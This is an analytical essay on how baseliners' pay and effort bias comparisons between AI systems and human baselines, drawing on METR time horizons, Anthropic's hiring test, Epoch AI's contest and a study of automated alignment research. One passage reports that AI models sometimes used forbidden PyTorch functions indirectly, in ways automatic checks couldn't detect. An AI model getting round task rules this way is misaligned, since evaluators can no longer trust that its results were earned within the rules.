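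The company Surge AI recruited 28 researchers from a group of experts it had already screened. They had worked on AI safety for at least one year, and 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours in the study. They earned $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea, or at most $1,200 an idea. Chen and colleagues mention no bonus for a good idea. Hourly pay gave the researchers no reason to rush within the eight hours, unlike the flat $300 in the earlier study.

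Participants described their training method and data in an online form. Surge AI tracked their time and checked that the work was original, and a second expert reviewed each proposal for technical soundness. These checks can catch a careless submission, but they can't show whether a sound proposal was the participant's best work. Participants could use AI assistants to find papers and write up their ideas, so a long, polished proposal is weaker evidence of effort.

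The 28 researchers produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. On each of the seven, the best AI method outperformed the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. Anthropic, which ran the fellowship programme behind the study, reports that AI methods closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, compared with 20 percent for human researchers.

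Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The team implemented each human idea once as written, and trained the model three times to allow for chance. Five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, repeatedly training a model, seeing its score and sharing the result.

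The scoring made that feedback especially valuable. For each test b, the team calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Each test measures how much of the gap to 1.0 a method closes, so a model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of it. The final score is the geometric mean of these results over three to five tests, so it is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method also scores zero if it noticeably harms the model's general abilities. An agent could see which test had failed and repair the method, but a person with the same faulty first draft kept the zero. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero and also passed the check on general abilities.

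The deception results suggest that refinement mattered more than the quality of the original ideas. The best human idea and the best AI method both worked mainly by training the model to give the same honest answers under pressure as it gives without pressure. They differed mostly in their refinements. The human author had described the proposed settings as starting values to tune, but nobody tuned them before the final score.

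The agents also had more chances to score well by luck. Their result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while people submitted about four ideas per behaviour. If all the methods were equally good and scores differed only through normally distributed noise, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value, and the best of four would score about one standard deviation above it.

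In a further test, the team gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own in another 30. The two groups scored similarly. This is weak evidence that the human ideas were reasonable first steps, since the agents could abandon a human idea after giving it a fair try.

The paper's abstract says that the researchers in the comparison developed "one-shot methods". The summary in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, leaves out "one-shot", and the post explains the limitation further down. The paper also warns that the participants may not represent the strongest researchers in the field, because people at leading AI companies may have greater incentives, more resources and more time to develop an idea.

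## Whether weak human effort makes AI look closer to parity

Parity is the claim that an AI system performs as well as the human baseline on a task or set of tasks. The argument that weak human effort exaggerates parity has four premises:

1. Baseliners achieved less than they could have with the time and tools they had.
2. Their shortfall lowered the human figure.
3. The AI system had no equal shortfall.
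4. Someone claims parity by comparing the AI system with that human figure.

If all four are true, the AI system is further from human performance than it appears.

There is good evidence that some baseliners performed below their best, but nobody has measured by how much. METR's reviewers saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their abilities, and the researchers who wrote proposals for Si and colleagues probably submitted one of the first good ideas they had. The size of the shortfall matters because a small one may not change a finding of parity. If an AI agent scores 0.05 above the human average, weak effort must have lowered that average by more than 0.05 for humans to have scored higher than the agent at full effort.

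A shortfall in the AI system has the opposite effect. If the gap is the human score minus the AI score, then:

apparent gap = true gap − human shortfall + AI shortfall

Suppose people could average 0.80 on a task and an AI agent could average 0.75. If people lose 0.10 through low effort and the agent loses nothing, the agent appears to be 0.05 ahead. If the agent also loses 0.10, perhaps by stopping too early, people appear to be 0.05 ahead, which is the true gap.

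Some comparisons with people are not claims of parity. For example, METR explains on its web page that an AI system with an eight-hour time horizon cannot necessarily do eight hours of a professional's daily work. The argument that weak human effort makes AI look closer to parity applies more directly when an evaluator counts an AI agent as successful for matching the average human score, or when someone compares the success rates of people and AI systems.

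### Shortfalls in AI systems

AI systems also gave up early. Kwa and colleagues sampled 32 failed o1 runs and attributed 16 to premature abandonment, more than to faulty reasoning and poor planning combined. Because they sampled only failures, the count doesn't show how often o1 abandoned tasks overall, and some of the abandoned runs would have failed anyway. They reported no similar count for human failures, so it is unclear whether o1 or the baseliners fell further short of what they could have done.

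METR also put limited effort into getting the best results from AI systems. It spent two to three engineer-weeks on the software around o1, and about as long on the software around the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It ran the other models with at most minor changes. Kwa and colleagues therefore describe their results as a reasonable lower bound and expect that some models could do better.

More than 80 percent of the successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what Kwa and colleagues assumed an expert would charge for the same task. For the price of one person's attempt, an evaluator could often have run the agent ten times and kept the best result, which substantially improves scores on some of the tasks.

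It is therefore doubtful that the models of that period had no equal shortfall in effort. The assumption may become more plausible as developers train agents to keep working, because an improvement to a model applies to every run, while an evaluator has to motivate each baseliner separately.

### Scores after a fixed number of hours

On fixed-time tasks, baseliners who stay but make little effort lower the score an AI agent has to reach. Suppose four baseliners each spend eight hours on a task and score 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Under METR's rule for RE-Bench, an agent succeeds if it reaches their average of 0.7, so an agent that scores 0.75 passes.

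Now suppose that the two people with the lowest scores would have reached 0.8 and 0.9 with full effort. The threshold would then be:

(0.8 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.875

The same agent now fails, although its own work is no worse.

Leaving early can have the opposite effect, because METR averages only the scores of people who worked seven to nine hours. If the person who scored 0.4 leaves after three hours, the other three scores average 0.8 and the agent fails. The standard is therefore higher when the weakest baseliners quit than when they stay and do little.

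A few thresholds of this kind can greatly change a time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set of tasks. Without the roughly 15 percent of tasks that are public, the horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributes the drop almost entirely to the five RE-Bench tasks then in the set, all of which are public. On four of these five, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0 to 50 percent of runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100 percent.

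Those runs count as successes because Opus 4.6 reached thresholds based on human scores. If baseliners could have scored much higher with more effort, some of the successes might become failures and the time horizon might fall by hours. METR doesn't report how far Opus 4.6 exceeded the thresholds, so raising them might also change nothing. METR thinks the scores are legitimate, since the model does well on similar optimisation problems and Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks.

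### Times to reach a target

On timed-to-finish tasks, human effort affects how long the task appears to be, and so how much credit an AI agent gets for completing it. It doesn't affect whether the agent passes, because the evaluator sets the target in advance.

Suppose four people would need 3, 5, 8 and 12 hours if they worked steadily until they finished. The recorded length, the geometric mean of the successful times, depends on who finishes and how quickly:

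| What happens | Successful times in hours | Recorded length |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works steadily and finishes | 3, 5, 8, 12 | 6.2 hours |
| Everyone works steadily, but METR stops them at eight hours | 3, 5, 8 | 4.9 hours |
| The two slower people quit | 3, 5 | 3.9 hours |
| The two slower people quit and the others take half as long again | 4.5, 7.5 | 5.8 hours |
| Everyone finishes but takes half as long again | 4.5, 7.5, 12, 18 | 9.2 hours |

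Low effort makes AI look worse when the slower people quit, because an agent that completes the task gets credit for 3.9 hours of human work instead of 6.2. If the two people who finish also dawdle, the recorded length rises to 5.8 hours, close to the correct 6.2. If everyone dawdles but nobody quits, the agent gets too much credit.

Time limits also remove slow times from the data. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, METR mostly stopped attempts at around eight hours. In the example, someone who needs 12 hours would fail under that rule however hard they tried, so about half of the drop from 6.2 to 3.9 hours would happen even with perfect effort.

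Kwa and colleagues conclude that using only the times from successful human attempts makes tasks look too short and understates AI performance. They expect the error to be largest on long tasks and think they may have underestimated how fast AI is improving. They don't estimate how much of the error is offset by slow work from the people who finished.

Random variation in human times causes a different error. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual baseline times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and its formula implies that averaging three successful times narrows the factor to about 1.8. But METR can't observe the true length, so it uses the average of the baseliners' times as an estimate. If the contract leads everyone to work slowly, or slow people to quit, that estimate is biased. Hiring more people on the same terms reduces the random error but not the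 bias.

This random variation probably makes the best AI systems look more capable than they are, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are partly those on which people happened to be slow. To estimate the effect, METR added random error to the human times, measured how much the horizons changed and extrapolated back to times without error. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, and for the best models it cannot rule out any reduction between 0 and 60 percent. Its model also does not yet include failed human attempts, and including them would probably raise the horizons again.

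### The human time horizon

When human participants quit, AI looks better in a comparison of success rates, because a person who could finish a task but leaves after an hour counts as a failure.

The baseliners' own time horizon of about an hour and a half has this problem. Kwa and colleagues reason that a person given eight hours should have a horizon of about eight hours. Taken literally, the much lower figure implied that the best AI systems would overtake people in less than seven months, and OpenAI's o3 did exceed that figure.

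Kwa and colleagues reject a literal reading of the human horizon because METR gave baseliners incentives to quit, and they warn that it isn't directly comparable with an AI system's. The human horizon is also hard to correct. Raising it to eight hours would assume that low effort caused every shortfall, but baseliners without the right expertise would have failed at any rate of pay. A motivated group would therefore probably have a horizon longer than an hour and a half, but not necessarily as long as eight hours.

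### Where human and AI success rates cross

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, compares AI systems' success rates with those of the baseliners. It criticizes METR for requiring the same 50 percent success rate from an AI system at every task length, even though people also succeed less often on longer tasks. An AI system could therefore be better than people at every length and still have a short horizon by METR's measure.

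The author therefore looks for the task length at which an AI system stops being more reliable than METR's baseliners. On a graph of success rates against task length, this is where the human and AI curves cross. In METR's notation, with logarithms to base 2, it is:

log t* = (β_A log h_A − β_H log h_H) / (β_A − β_H)

Here h_A and h_H are the 50 percent time horizons of the AI system and the baseliners, and β_A and β_H describe how steeply their success rates fall as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a longer horizon than the baseliners (137 minutes compared with 98), but its success rate falls faster, so it is more reliable than they are on tasks of up to about four and a half hours and less reliable on longer ones.

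For Claude Opus 4.5, the curves cross at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The crossing can be this late because the two curves are almost parallel. The human β is 0.38 and Claude's is 0.40, so the formula divides by a difference of only 0.02. With Claude's horizon of 289 minutes, these rounded values put the crossing at about 240 billion minutes. If Claude's β were 0.42, the crossing would be at about 8 million minutes, or 16 years. The author warns readers not to take the specific figure of 444 billion seriously.

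Because METR considers its baseliners poorly motivated, the author also tests what would happen with better human results. METR's human curve gives a 22 percent success rate on 16-hour tasks. The author raises this to 50 percent by flattening the curve, while leaving the success rate on one-minute tasks unchanged. Claude's crossing point then falls from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes, slightly below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which falls from 440 minutes to 39.4 minutes.

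The success rates themselves change much less than the crossing point. These are the rates that the rounded values imply:

| Task length | METR's baseliners | Hypothetical stronger baseliners | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 82% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 73% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 62% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 50% | 33% |

Claude is ahead of METR's baseliners at all four task lengths. It is also ahead of the stronger group at 15 minutes, but two percentage points behind at an hour and 17 points behind at 16 hours. Better human effort could therefore overturn a claim of parity on long tasks even if the AI system stayed the same.

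The stronger group is hypothetical. Nobody has measured how often well-motivated people complete METR's 16-hour tasks, and the true figure could be 30 percent or 80 percent. The test also changes only the human success rates. If more people persisted, METR would record more slow successes, so its estimates of task length would increase and Claude's horizon would rise. An evaluator would need data on individual human attempts to calculate both effects.

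In the discussion below the post, the author concludes only that Claude had roughly caught up with METR's existing baselines, not necessarily with properly motivated engineers.

The author also projects when AI systems will be more reliable than people at every task length. This date depends much less on the human success rate. It moves from September 2026 with METR's baseliners to December 2026 if people complete half of the 16-hour tasks, and to April 2027 if they complete 80 percent. The author fitted the curve behind these dates to a small number of models before adding Claude Opus 4.5, and the choice between that curve and a slower one depends on which models the author includes.

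### Witkin's criticism of METR's pay

Other critics think METR's human times are too long. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that paying people by the hour is the worst way to measure how long they take, because they earn more by working slowly. He gives the base pay for HCAST as $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour. Only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus, so he argues that an average baseliner gained by slowing down. If he is right, METR overstates the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

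The incentive to work slowly that Witkin describes is strongest for contractors with no other task to start. He doesn't weigh it against the incentive to quit under METR's payment terms, and quitting removes slow times from the data. Nobody can tell from the payment terms whether the recorded times are too long or too short without also knowing how many people worked slowly and how many quit.

Witkin also relies on evidence that has more to do with familiarity than effort, namely the time baseliners spent reading instructions and a comparison in which METR's own maintainers were much faster than contractors. He concludes that an AI system able to do five hours of a contractor's work might replace only an hour of an expert's. This is a serious objection to some uses of the time horizon, but it would apply even if every contractor worked as hard as possible.

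METR accepts this distinction and describes its time horizon as closer to what a new employee or remote contractor can do. Kwa and colleagues found that AI agents' results on the maintainers' problems were reasonably consistent with the contractors' times, but the maintainers' own times predicted those results badly. In 30 runs, no AI agent completed a problem that maintainers solved in under five minutes.

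Witkin also objects to the sample. He reports that METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks and estimates that it had about three successful baselines per task, many by the same people. He adds that METR calculates its margins of error as if the human times were exact. METR agrees that its model leaves out uncertainty in task lengths. An independent reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, also treats the human times as known because its author lacked the raw data. The author warns that this makes the margins of error too narrow.

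Kwa and colleagues' test with random errors in the human times covers only part of this uncertainty. They applied a separate random factor to each task, so the errors tended to cancel out. An incentive that makes most baseliners slow, or makes most slow baseliners quit, would shift the human times for many tasks in the same direction.

### Errors in the level and in the trend

METR had not commented on Witkin's arguments when his article appeared. In January 2026 it published a note that responds to critics in general and does not name him. METR acknowledges there that different reasonable ways of calculating human times could change time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. The note's author argues that the rate of improvement matters more than any model's exact horizon.

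An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor changes the level of the horizons but not their rate of growth. METR's equation uses only the difference log h − log t, where h is an AI system's horizon and t is the human time for a task. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, each log t is too high by the same amount, and the fitted log h rises by that amount too. Every AI system's horizon is then twice as long, but the horizons' doubling time stays the same.

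Kwa and colleagues use o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, to show how the effect of an error in the horizon differs from that of an error in the doubling time. Reaching 167 hours, or a month of human work, would take eight doublings, or about 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If METR had overstated o1's horizon by a factor of two, AI would need one more doubling, which adds 0.6 years. If each doubling took twice as long as METR estimated, the delay would be another 4.8 years.

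AI systems have improved faster since the paper. According to the January note, horizons grew about sixfold in the following nine months, doubling every three and a half months. At that pace, even a tenfold error changes the date by only about a year. The independent reanalysis estimates that METR overstates horizons at an 80 percent success rate by roughly a factor of ten, but finds that correcting this shifts forecasts by no more than about a year.

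Witkin replies that the errors are unlikely to be constant. People with the right expertise might speed up more on long tasks than on short ones, in which case METR's trend is too steep. But quitting would make the trend too shallow, because it removes the slowest times mainly from long tasks.

METR's answer is that its tasks range in length over a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If quitting makes the longest tasks look half as long as they are and leaves the shortest ones correct, the true range is 14.3 doublings, and each doubling took about 7 percent less time than METR calculated. The same error matters more over a shorter period. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, the measured horizon rose from 59 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, or 2.3 doublings. If METR's figure for the later model was half the true value, there were 3.3 doublings, and each took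 30 percent less time. Tom Cunningham's concern about measuring the acceleration in 2025 is therefore consistent with METR's confidence in the long-term trend.

In the discussion below his article on Transformer, Witkin says people should conclude nothing from METR's graph except that AI is getting better at software engineering. This goes too far, since plausible errors in human effort are tiny compared with a 10,000-fold range. But METR's defence of the trend doesn't support a claim of parity. That claim depends on the level of human performance at one time, and a twofold difference in the human figure can change whether the claim is true.

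### Job applicants at Anthropic

People who want a job have a much stronger reason to try than contractors who are paid for an afternoon. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a test that Anthropic has given to more than 1,000 applicants for its performance engineering team since early 2024. Applicants receive a slow program for a simulated chip and make it run in as few clock cycles as possible, using AI tools if they want. The test helped Anthropic hire dozens of engineers. Many applicants worked past the original four-hour limit because they enjoyed the problem.

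AI systems still overtook most of the applicants. Hume estimates that by May 2025, more than half of them would have done better by handing the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone's four-hour result. Hume made the test harder and shortened it to two hours, but Claude Opus 4.5 passed Anthropic's hiring threshold in less than an hour and matched the best human result within the two-hour limit.

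Low stakes cannot explain these results. Comparing AI with the best applicant is also much less sensitive to effort than comparing it with the average, because it doesn't matter how many of the others were tired or careless. At least on this kind of optimisation problem, with a short time limit, AI reached parity with people who had good reason to do their best.

The best applicant relied heavily on Claude 4, so an unaided person might have done worse. But people typically spent half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, which left little time to use their skill. Hume had no low-stakes group to compare with the applicants, so the test doesn't show how much the prospect of a job improved their results. The test may also have attracted people who were either less or more skilled than METR's baseliners.

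Claude Opus 4.5 also stopped early on the test because it concluded, as most people did, that the chip's memory speed made further improvement impossible. When Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found a way around the limit. A casual session with the model produced a program that took 1,790 cycles, about the same as the best human result in two hours. With software that let it use more computing power, the model reached 1,579 cycles in two hours and 1,487 in eleven and a half. An evaluator who accepted its first answer would have underestimated the model, as can happen with a baseliner who gives up.

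People did better with more time. When Hume wrote in January 2026, the fastest human solution without a time limit was still substantially better than anything Claude had produced, including a later run that reached 1,363 cycles. Claude could therefore appear to match people at two hours on this problem while still falling short of those willing to keep working.

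## How to pay baseliners and check their effort

Hume's applicants were competing for a job, and few evaluators can offer one to everyone who attempts a task. Evaluators can instead change the contract and collect evidence of baseliners' effort. Every such measure costs money, and most give baseliners a new way to earn more without doing better work.

### Bonuses for progress

METR's relative bonus goes to one person, so it stops motivating anyone who believes they have lost. An evaluator could instead use the same money to reward each baseliner's progress, which would give those far behind the leader a reason to keep working. On the task of making a trading program 30 times faster, METR's formula gives a relative bonus of $800 if baseliners take eight hours on average. Split four ways, the $800 would pay each baseliner $100 for a fivefold speed-up and another $100 for a fifteenfold one.

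The simplest progress bonus pays for each correct answer. In one trip-planning experiment that Kaur and colleagues examine, participants earned £8 an hour plus £0.20 per correct answer. Their pay averaged £8.44 an hour, about 5 percent of which came from the bonus. Research tasks rarely divide into separate answers, so the evaluator has to choose milestones to reward instead.

Paying bonuses for milestones can steer people towards the wrong method. A few quick changes to the Python code might give a fivefold speed-up within an hour but never reach thirtyfold, while a complete rewrite for the graphics processor might bring no gain until the fifth hour. A baseliner who is trying to earn the bonuses will start with the quick changes. People can also learn something about how the task works from a list of milestones, so the evaluator has to give the AI agent the same list.

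Replacing the relative bonus removes METR's only direct payment for speed. An evaluator could still reward speed by first running a pilot study, which Kaur and colleagues recommend for estimating how long a task takes and checking whether people find the pay fair. After timing two or three people in the pilot, the evaluator could offer later baseliners a bonus for beating the average time, and tell them the size of the bonus and the time to beat before they start. The pilot participants would have worked under different pay terms, so the evaluator shouldn't average their times with the later ones.

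Some work cannot be scored automatically. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) told online workers that bonuses would depend on the quality of their work, then paid everyone the same $1 bonus for each completed piece. Base pay was $5 for about 25 minutes. The researchers reason that the equal payments could not affect the incentive because they came well after the work. This approach saves the cost of judging quality, but it misleads participants and would probably fail with contractors who attempt many tasks, because they would soon notice that careless work earns the same bonus.

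### Pay that doesn't reward switching

Under METR's terms, a contractor who falls behind can earn more per hour by starting another task. Assigning a fixed list of tasks removes that incentive. Suppose METR assigns a contractor five tasks and offers no others. Giving up on one doesn't make another available, so the contractor loses the chance of a completion bonus and gains only free time. In the earlier example, where staying pays $150 an hour, the contractor would then have a financial reason to leave only if other work paid more.

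A fixed list also brings back the incentive to work slowly, so the evaluator has to limit paid hours, which will cut off some slow but honest attempts. Poor matches between people and tasks also matter more. Kwa and colleagues tried to give baseliners suitable tasks but doubt that they always succeeded. An evaluator could let people swap a task after reading the instructions but before the clock starts, and record the swaps.

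Requiring a minimum time before quitting discourages quick guesses. In the earlier example, a contractor who dropped hopeless tasks after one hour could average about $179 an hour on fresh tasks. A two-hour minimum would lower this to about $169. If 40 percent of attempts are hopeless, the extra hour adds $40 to the average cost of an attempt.

If baseliners must spend at least two hours on a task, someone who gives up after one hour may leave it open for the second without working on it. The record would then misleadingly show a two-hour attempt. A minimum time may work better as a condition for a particular payment. For example, METR could limit the shared bonus for tasks that nobody completes to people who worked for at least two hours. Others could still leave whenever they liked and keep their hourly pay.

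### Epoch AI's mathematics competition

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, avoided much of the switching problem by holding a one-day contest, during which no better-paid task was available. In March 2025, about 40 people, including strong undergraduates and subject experts, formed eight teams of four or five. They had four and a half hours to solve 23 of the 300 very difficult mathematics questions in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark.

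Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports prizes of $1,000 for first place, $800 for second and $400 for third, meant to encourage high performance. Other participants received $150 to encourage them to take part. This works out to $33 per hour of the contest, far below METR's rate, but Epoch AI also promised to acknowledge participants in its publication. Three of the eight teams won a prize, so a team in the middle had more reason to continue than a METR baseliner who has lost the race.

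The size of the incentive is unclear. The original announcement, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*, promised a prize pool of $10,000, but the three prizes add up to $2,200. The figures would roughly match if every member of a winning team received the full amount, because teams of four or five would have won about $9,900 in total. If a team of five shared $1,000, each member would have received $200, only $50 more than people on the losing teams. In both cases, team members who did little would have earned as much as their teammates.

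Epoch AI also used the scoring system to encourage teams to answer questions from a range of subjects, not only the general ones. Teams earned two points for each advanced problem they solved and one point for each general problem. They earned an extra point for each of the five subject areas in which they solved at least one problem.

The prize depended on points, but Epoch AI compared people with AI by the share of problems solved, with every problem counting equally. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22 percent of the problems, and the average team solved 19 percent. Suppose a team can spend its last half hour on a general problem it is sure to solve, worth one point, or on its first topology problem, worth three points, with a 40 percent chance of success. The topology problem is the better choice for the prize because it earns 1.2 points on average, but choosing it lowers the expected number of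 solved problems by 0.6. That is about the gap between o4-mini and the average team, so if every team made one such choice, the scoring system alone could explain nearly all of o4-mini's lead.

### Cheating, AI tools and unscored work

Larger bonuses make cheating more profitable. On a four-hour task, METR's two bonuses are worth $600 to the fastest person, and a baseliner could win them by getting a solution from an earlier baseliner or an AI system. METR allows baseliners to use the internet but forbids language models. Its screen recordings can't show what someone does on a phone or a second computer. Epoch AI also banned generative AI and contact with people outside the team. Organisers can enforce such rules more easily in a supervised room, but few engineers would travel to one for a 40-hour task.

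An evaluator can avoid the problem by allowing AI tools. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, let its baseliners use Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.8. Each task had two baseliners, neither of whom had written it, and a flexible limit of four hours. The AI agent scored below the better of the two baseliners on most tasks, and on three tasks it did no better than either of them.

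Under this rule nobody needs to hide their use of AI, but low effort can now make humans and the AI agent look equally capable. The agent in the comparison also ran on Opus 4.8, so a baseliner who just submits the assistant's work will get a score close to the agent's, and that score is weak evidence of human ability. Human and agent scores had a correlation of about 0.81 across tasks. Some tasks may have been harder for everyone, but the same pattern would appear if people left most of the work to the assistant. To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator could run the assistant alone with only the task instructions, then pay people a bonus for improving on its score.

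Score-linked bonuses also encourage people to neglect anything the scoring program doesn't check. One RE-Bench task forbids certain functions from PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Kwa and colleagues found that AI models sometimes used forbidden methods indirectly, in ways automatic checks couldn't detect, though this hardly affected their results. A baseliner with several hundred dollars at stake could do the same.

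A reviewer could read each solution before the evaluator pays the bonus. When METR had people mark solutions to problems from its own code, contractors averaged eight minutes per solution and maintainers averaged three and a half. At the contractors' pace, reviewing 450 solutions would take 60 hours and cost $6,000 at $100 an hour. The choice of reviewer matters more than the cost, because maintainers' marks correlated with each other at 88 to 91 percent, compared with 50 to 60 percent for contractors' marks.

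### Evidence of effort

METR often couldn't tell why baseliners stopped. They could fill in a short form when they quit, saying whether they ran out of ideas, lacked some knowledge, were tired or bored, were interrupted, suspected a fault in the task or expected to earn more on another one. They could also estimate how much longer they would need. If the form takes two minutes, it costs about $3 at $100 an hour.

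*AppSci-Bench* asked its baseliners to rate each task's difficulty from 1 to 5. Such ratings would also help to explain why baseliners quit, since someone who gives up on a task they consider easy probably had the skill to finish it.

Contractors may not answer honestly when asked why they quit a task, because "too difficult" sounds better than "boring" to a company that decides who gets more work. The evaluator can promise that the answers won't affect future work, and can compare the answers with what contractors do. If contractors blame difficulty but quit mostly when new tasks become available, money is probably part of the reason.

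Activity logs record commands, edits, test runs and pauses. They can show that someone left the clock running during lunch, but neither logs nor screen recordings can show whether a person at the keyboard is thinking. If pay depends on the log, people can type more without achieving more. An evaluator could instead use logs to choose which screen recordings to watch. At $100 an hour, watching 5 percent of METR's human attempts at normal speed would cost less than $13,000. Close monitoring may also put off some good engineers.

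The evaluator can also ask people how their attempt compares with their normal work. Si and colleagues' participants ranked their research proposals as fairly ordinary, which no one could have learned from a log or a recording. An evaluator should ask before people learn their score, because someone who has just failed may claim not to have tried. It is harder to be falsely modest when answering a specific question than when ranking one's own work. One such question is which tests the person would have run before giving the same program to an employer.

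Kaur and colleagues recommend asking participants at the end whether the pay was fair and whether the bonus motivated them. If results are worse than in the pilot study and many of them complain about the pay, low motivation is a more likely explanation.

Researchers can also check for differences in effort without collecting new data. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the fastest human time on each task with at least two baselines, then using only the slowest. The results were largely the same, which suggests that differences in effort between baseliners don't explain the trend in AI time horizons. This check can't detect an incentive that slowed everyone down.

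### Design steps and reporting

Kaur and colleagues divide the design of a payment scheme into five steps, which an evaluator could apply to a human baseline as follows:

1. Decide what the payment is for. Measuring the best that skilled people can do requires stronger incentives than measuring what an ordinary contractor delivers.
2. Set the base pay according to the difficulty of the task, the skills it needs, the minimum wage, earlier studies and a pilot. What similar studies paid can influence what people consider fair.
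3. Design the bonus, including its size, the measure of performance and the rule that turns performance into money.
4. Ask participants about their motivation and the fairness of the pay.
5. Consider whether the scheme had the intended effect or caused new problems.

Large bonuses may not produce better work, heavy penalties can discourage people from taking part, and bonuses that depend on luck may discourage the best performers.

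They also advise against rewarding the behaviour a study is trying to observe. For the trip-planning experiment, they considered a higher bonus for correct answers when the AI system was wrong, but decided against it because the aim was to see how much people would rely on the system without encouragement. An evaluator who wants to know how long engineers normally take should avoid a bonus for speed. But METR asks baseliners to work as quickly as possible, so a speed bonus suits its purpose.

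The five steps come from research on online workers, who mostly did short tasks. Kaur and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether following the steps improves results.

Their reporting template includes the purpose of the payment, the base rate and the reason for it, the maximum bonus, and how researchers measured and rewarded performance. It also includes both the average and the median of participants' earnings, which can differ greatly when one person wins most of the bonus money. In the earlier example of three METR baseliners who earned $400, $167 and $129 an hour, the average is $232 and the median is $167.

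*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers also have to report any differences between the human and AI tests, or explain why they have no human baseline. For day-long research tasks, readers also need to know how many people quit early, what reasons they gave and what the evaluator had told them about the bonus.

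### A randomised pay experiment

An evaluator could test a remedy by randomly assigning baseliners to one of two contracts, such as METR's current terms and a version with progress bonuses, and giving both groups the same tasks. The evaluator should reveal the contract only after people accept a task. Otherwise, those who dislike one contract could decline, and the groups would no longer be comparable. Both contracts would have to pay at least the advertised rate.

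If one contract pays more in total than another, the experiment can't separate the effect of how much people are paid from the effect of how they are paid. Holstein and colleagues kept total pay equivalent across their bonus schemes, with hourly earnings of £11.40 to £13.80. A baseline experiment could do the same.

The number of attempts needed depends on how much human times vary. METR reports that using arithmetic means would make its average human times about 25 percent longer than using geometric means. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the ratio of the two means is:

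exp(σ² / 2) = 1.25

This gives a σ of about 0.67. Suppose the experiment should have an 80 percent chance of detecting that people take 25 percent longer under one contract, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The number of successful attempts needed in each group is:

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / (ln 1.25)² ≈ 141

If an attempt takes three hours and costs $150 an hour including bonuses, 282 successful attempts cost about $127,000.

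The true σ is probably higher, because METR has only about three successful attempts per task, and the two means of a small sample tend to be closer together than those of a large one. Correcting for this raises σ to about 0.82. METR separately estimates that 80 percent of human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, which implies a σ of about 0.86.

| Basis for the estimate | σ | Successes per group | Cost of the successful attempts |
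|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of 25 percent between the means | 0.67 | 141 | $127,000 |
| The same, corrected for three attempts per task | 0.82 | 212 | $191,000 |
| 80 percent of times within a factor of three | 0.86 | 232 | $209,000 |

These costs leave out failed attempts. At METR's success rate of 51 to 62 percent, 282 successes would take roughly 450 to 550 attempts. If failed attempts also lasted three hours, even the lowest estimate would rise to between $205,000 and $249,000. METR spent over $150,000 on baselines in total, not counting task bounties and the infrastructure for running baselines, according to a METR co-author's reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*.

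The calculation also assumes that a different person makes each attempt, and few evaluators could recruit hundreds of suitable engineers. If each person made five attempts under the same contract, a few fast people in one group could distort the result.

The evaluator can reduce both problems by giving each person both contracts. Half of the baseliners would do task A under the old contract and task B under the new one, and the other half would do the reverse. The evaluator would also randomise the order, in case people tire or resent losing a bonus they had before. Each person's speed then largely cancels out of the comparison. If ρ is the correlation between the same person's times on two tasks, after adjusting for the tasks' lengths and taking logarithms, the number of people needed is:

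people = n · (1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 and the lowest estimate of σ, the experiment needs 71 people and 142 successful attempts, which cost about $64,000. With a σ of 0.86, it needs 116 people and costs about $104,000.

Failures reduce this advantage, because a simple paired comparison can only use people who succeed at both tasks. If each attempt independently has a 60 percent chance of success, only 36 percent of people complete both. The evaluator would then need almost 200 people and 400 attempts, compared with about 470 attempts when each person receives one contract. A statistical model that also uses the unpaired successes would recover some of the saving.

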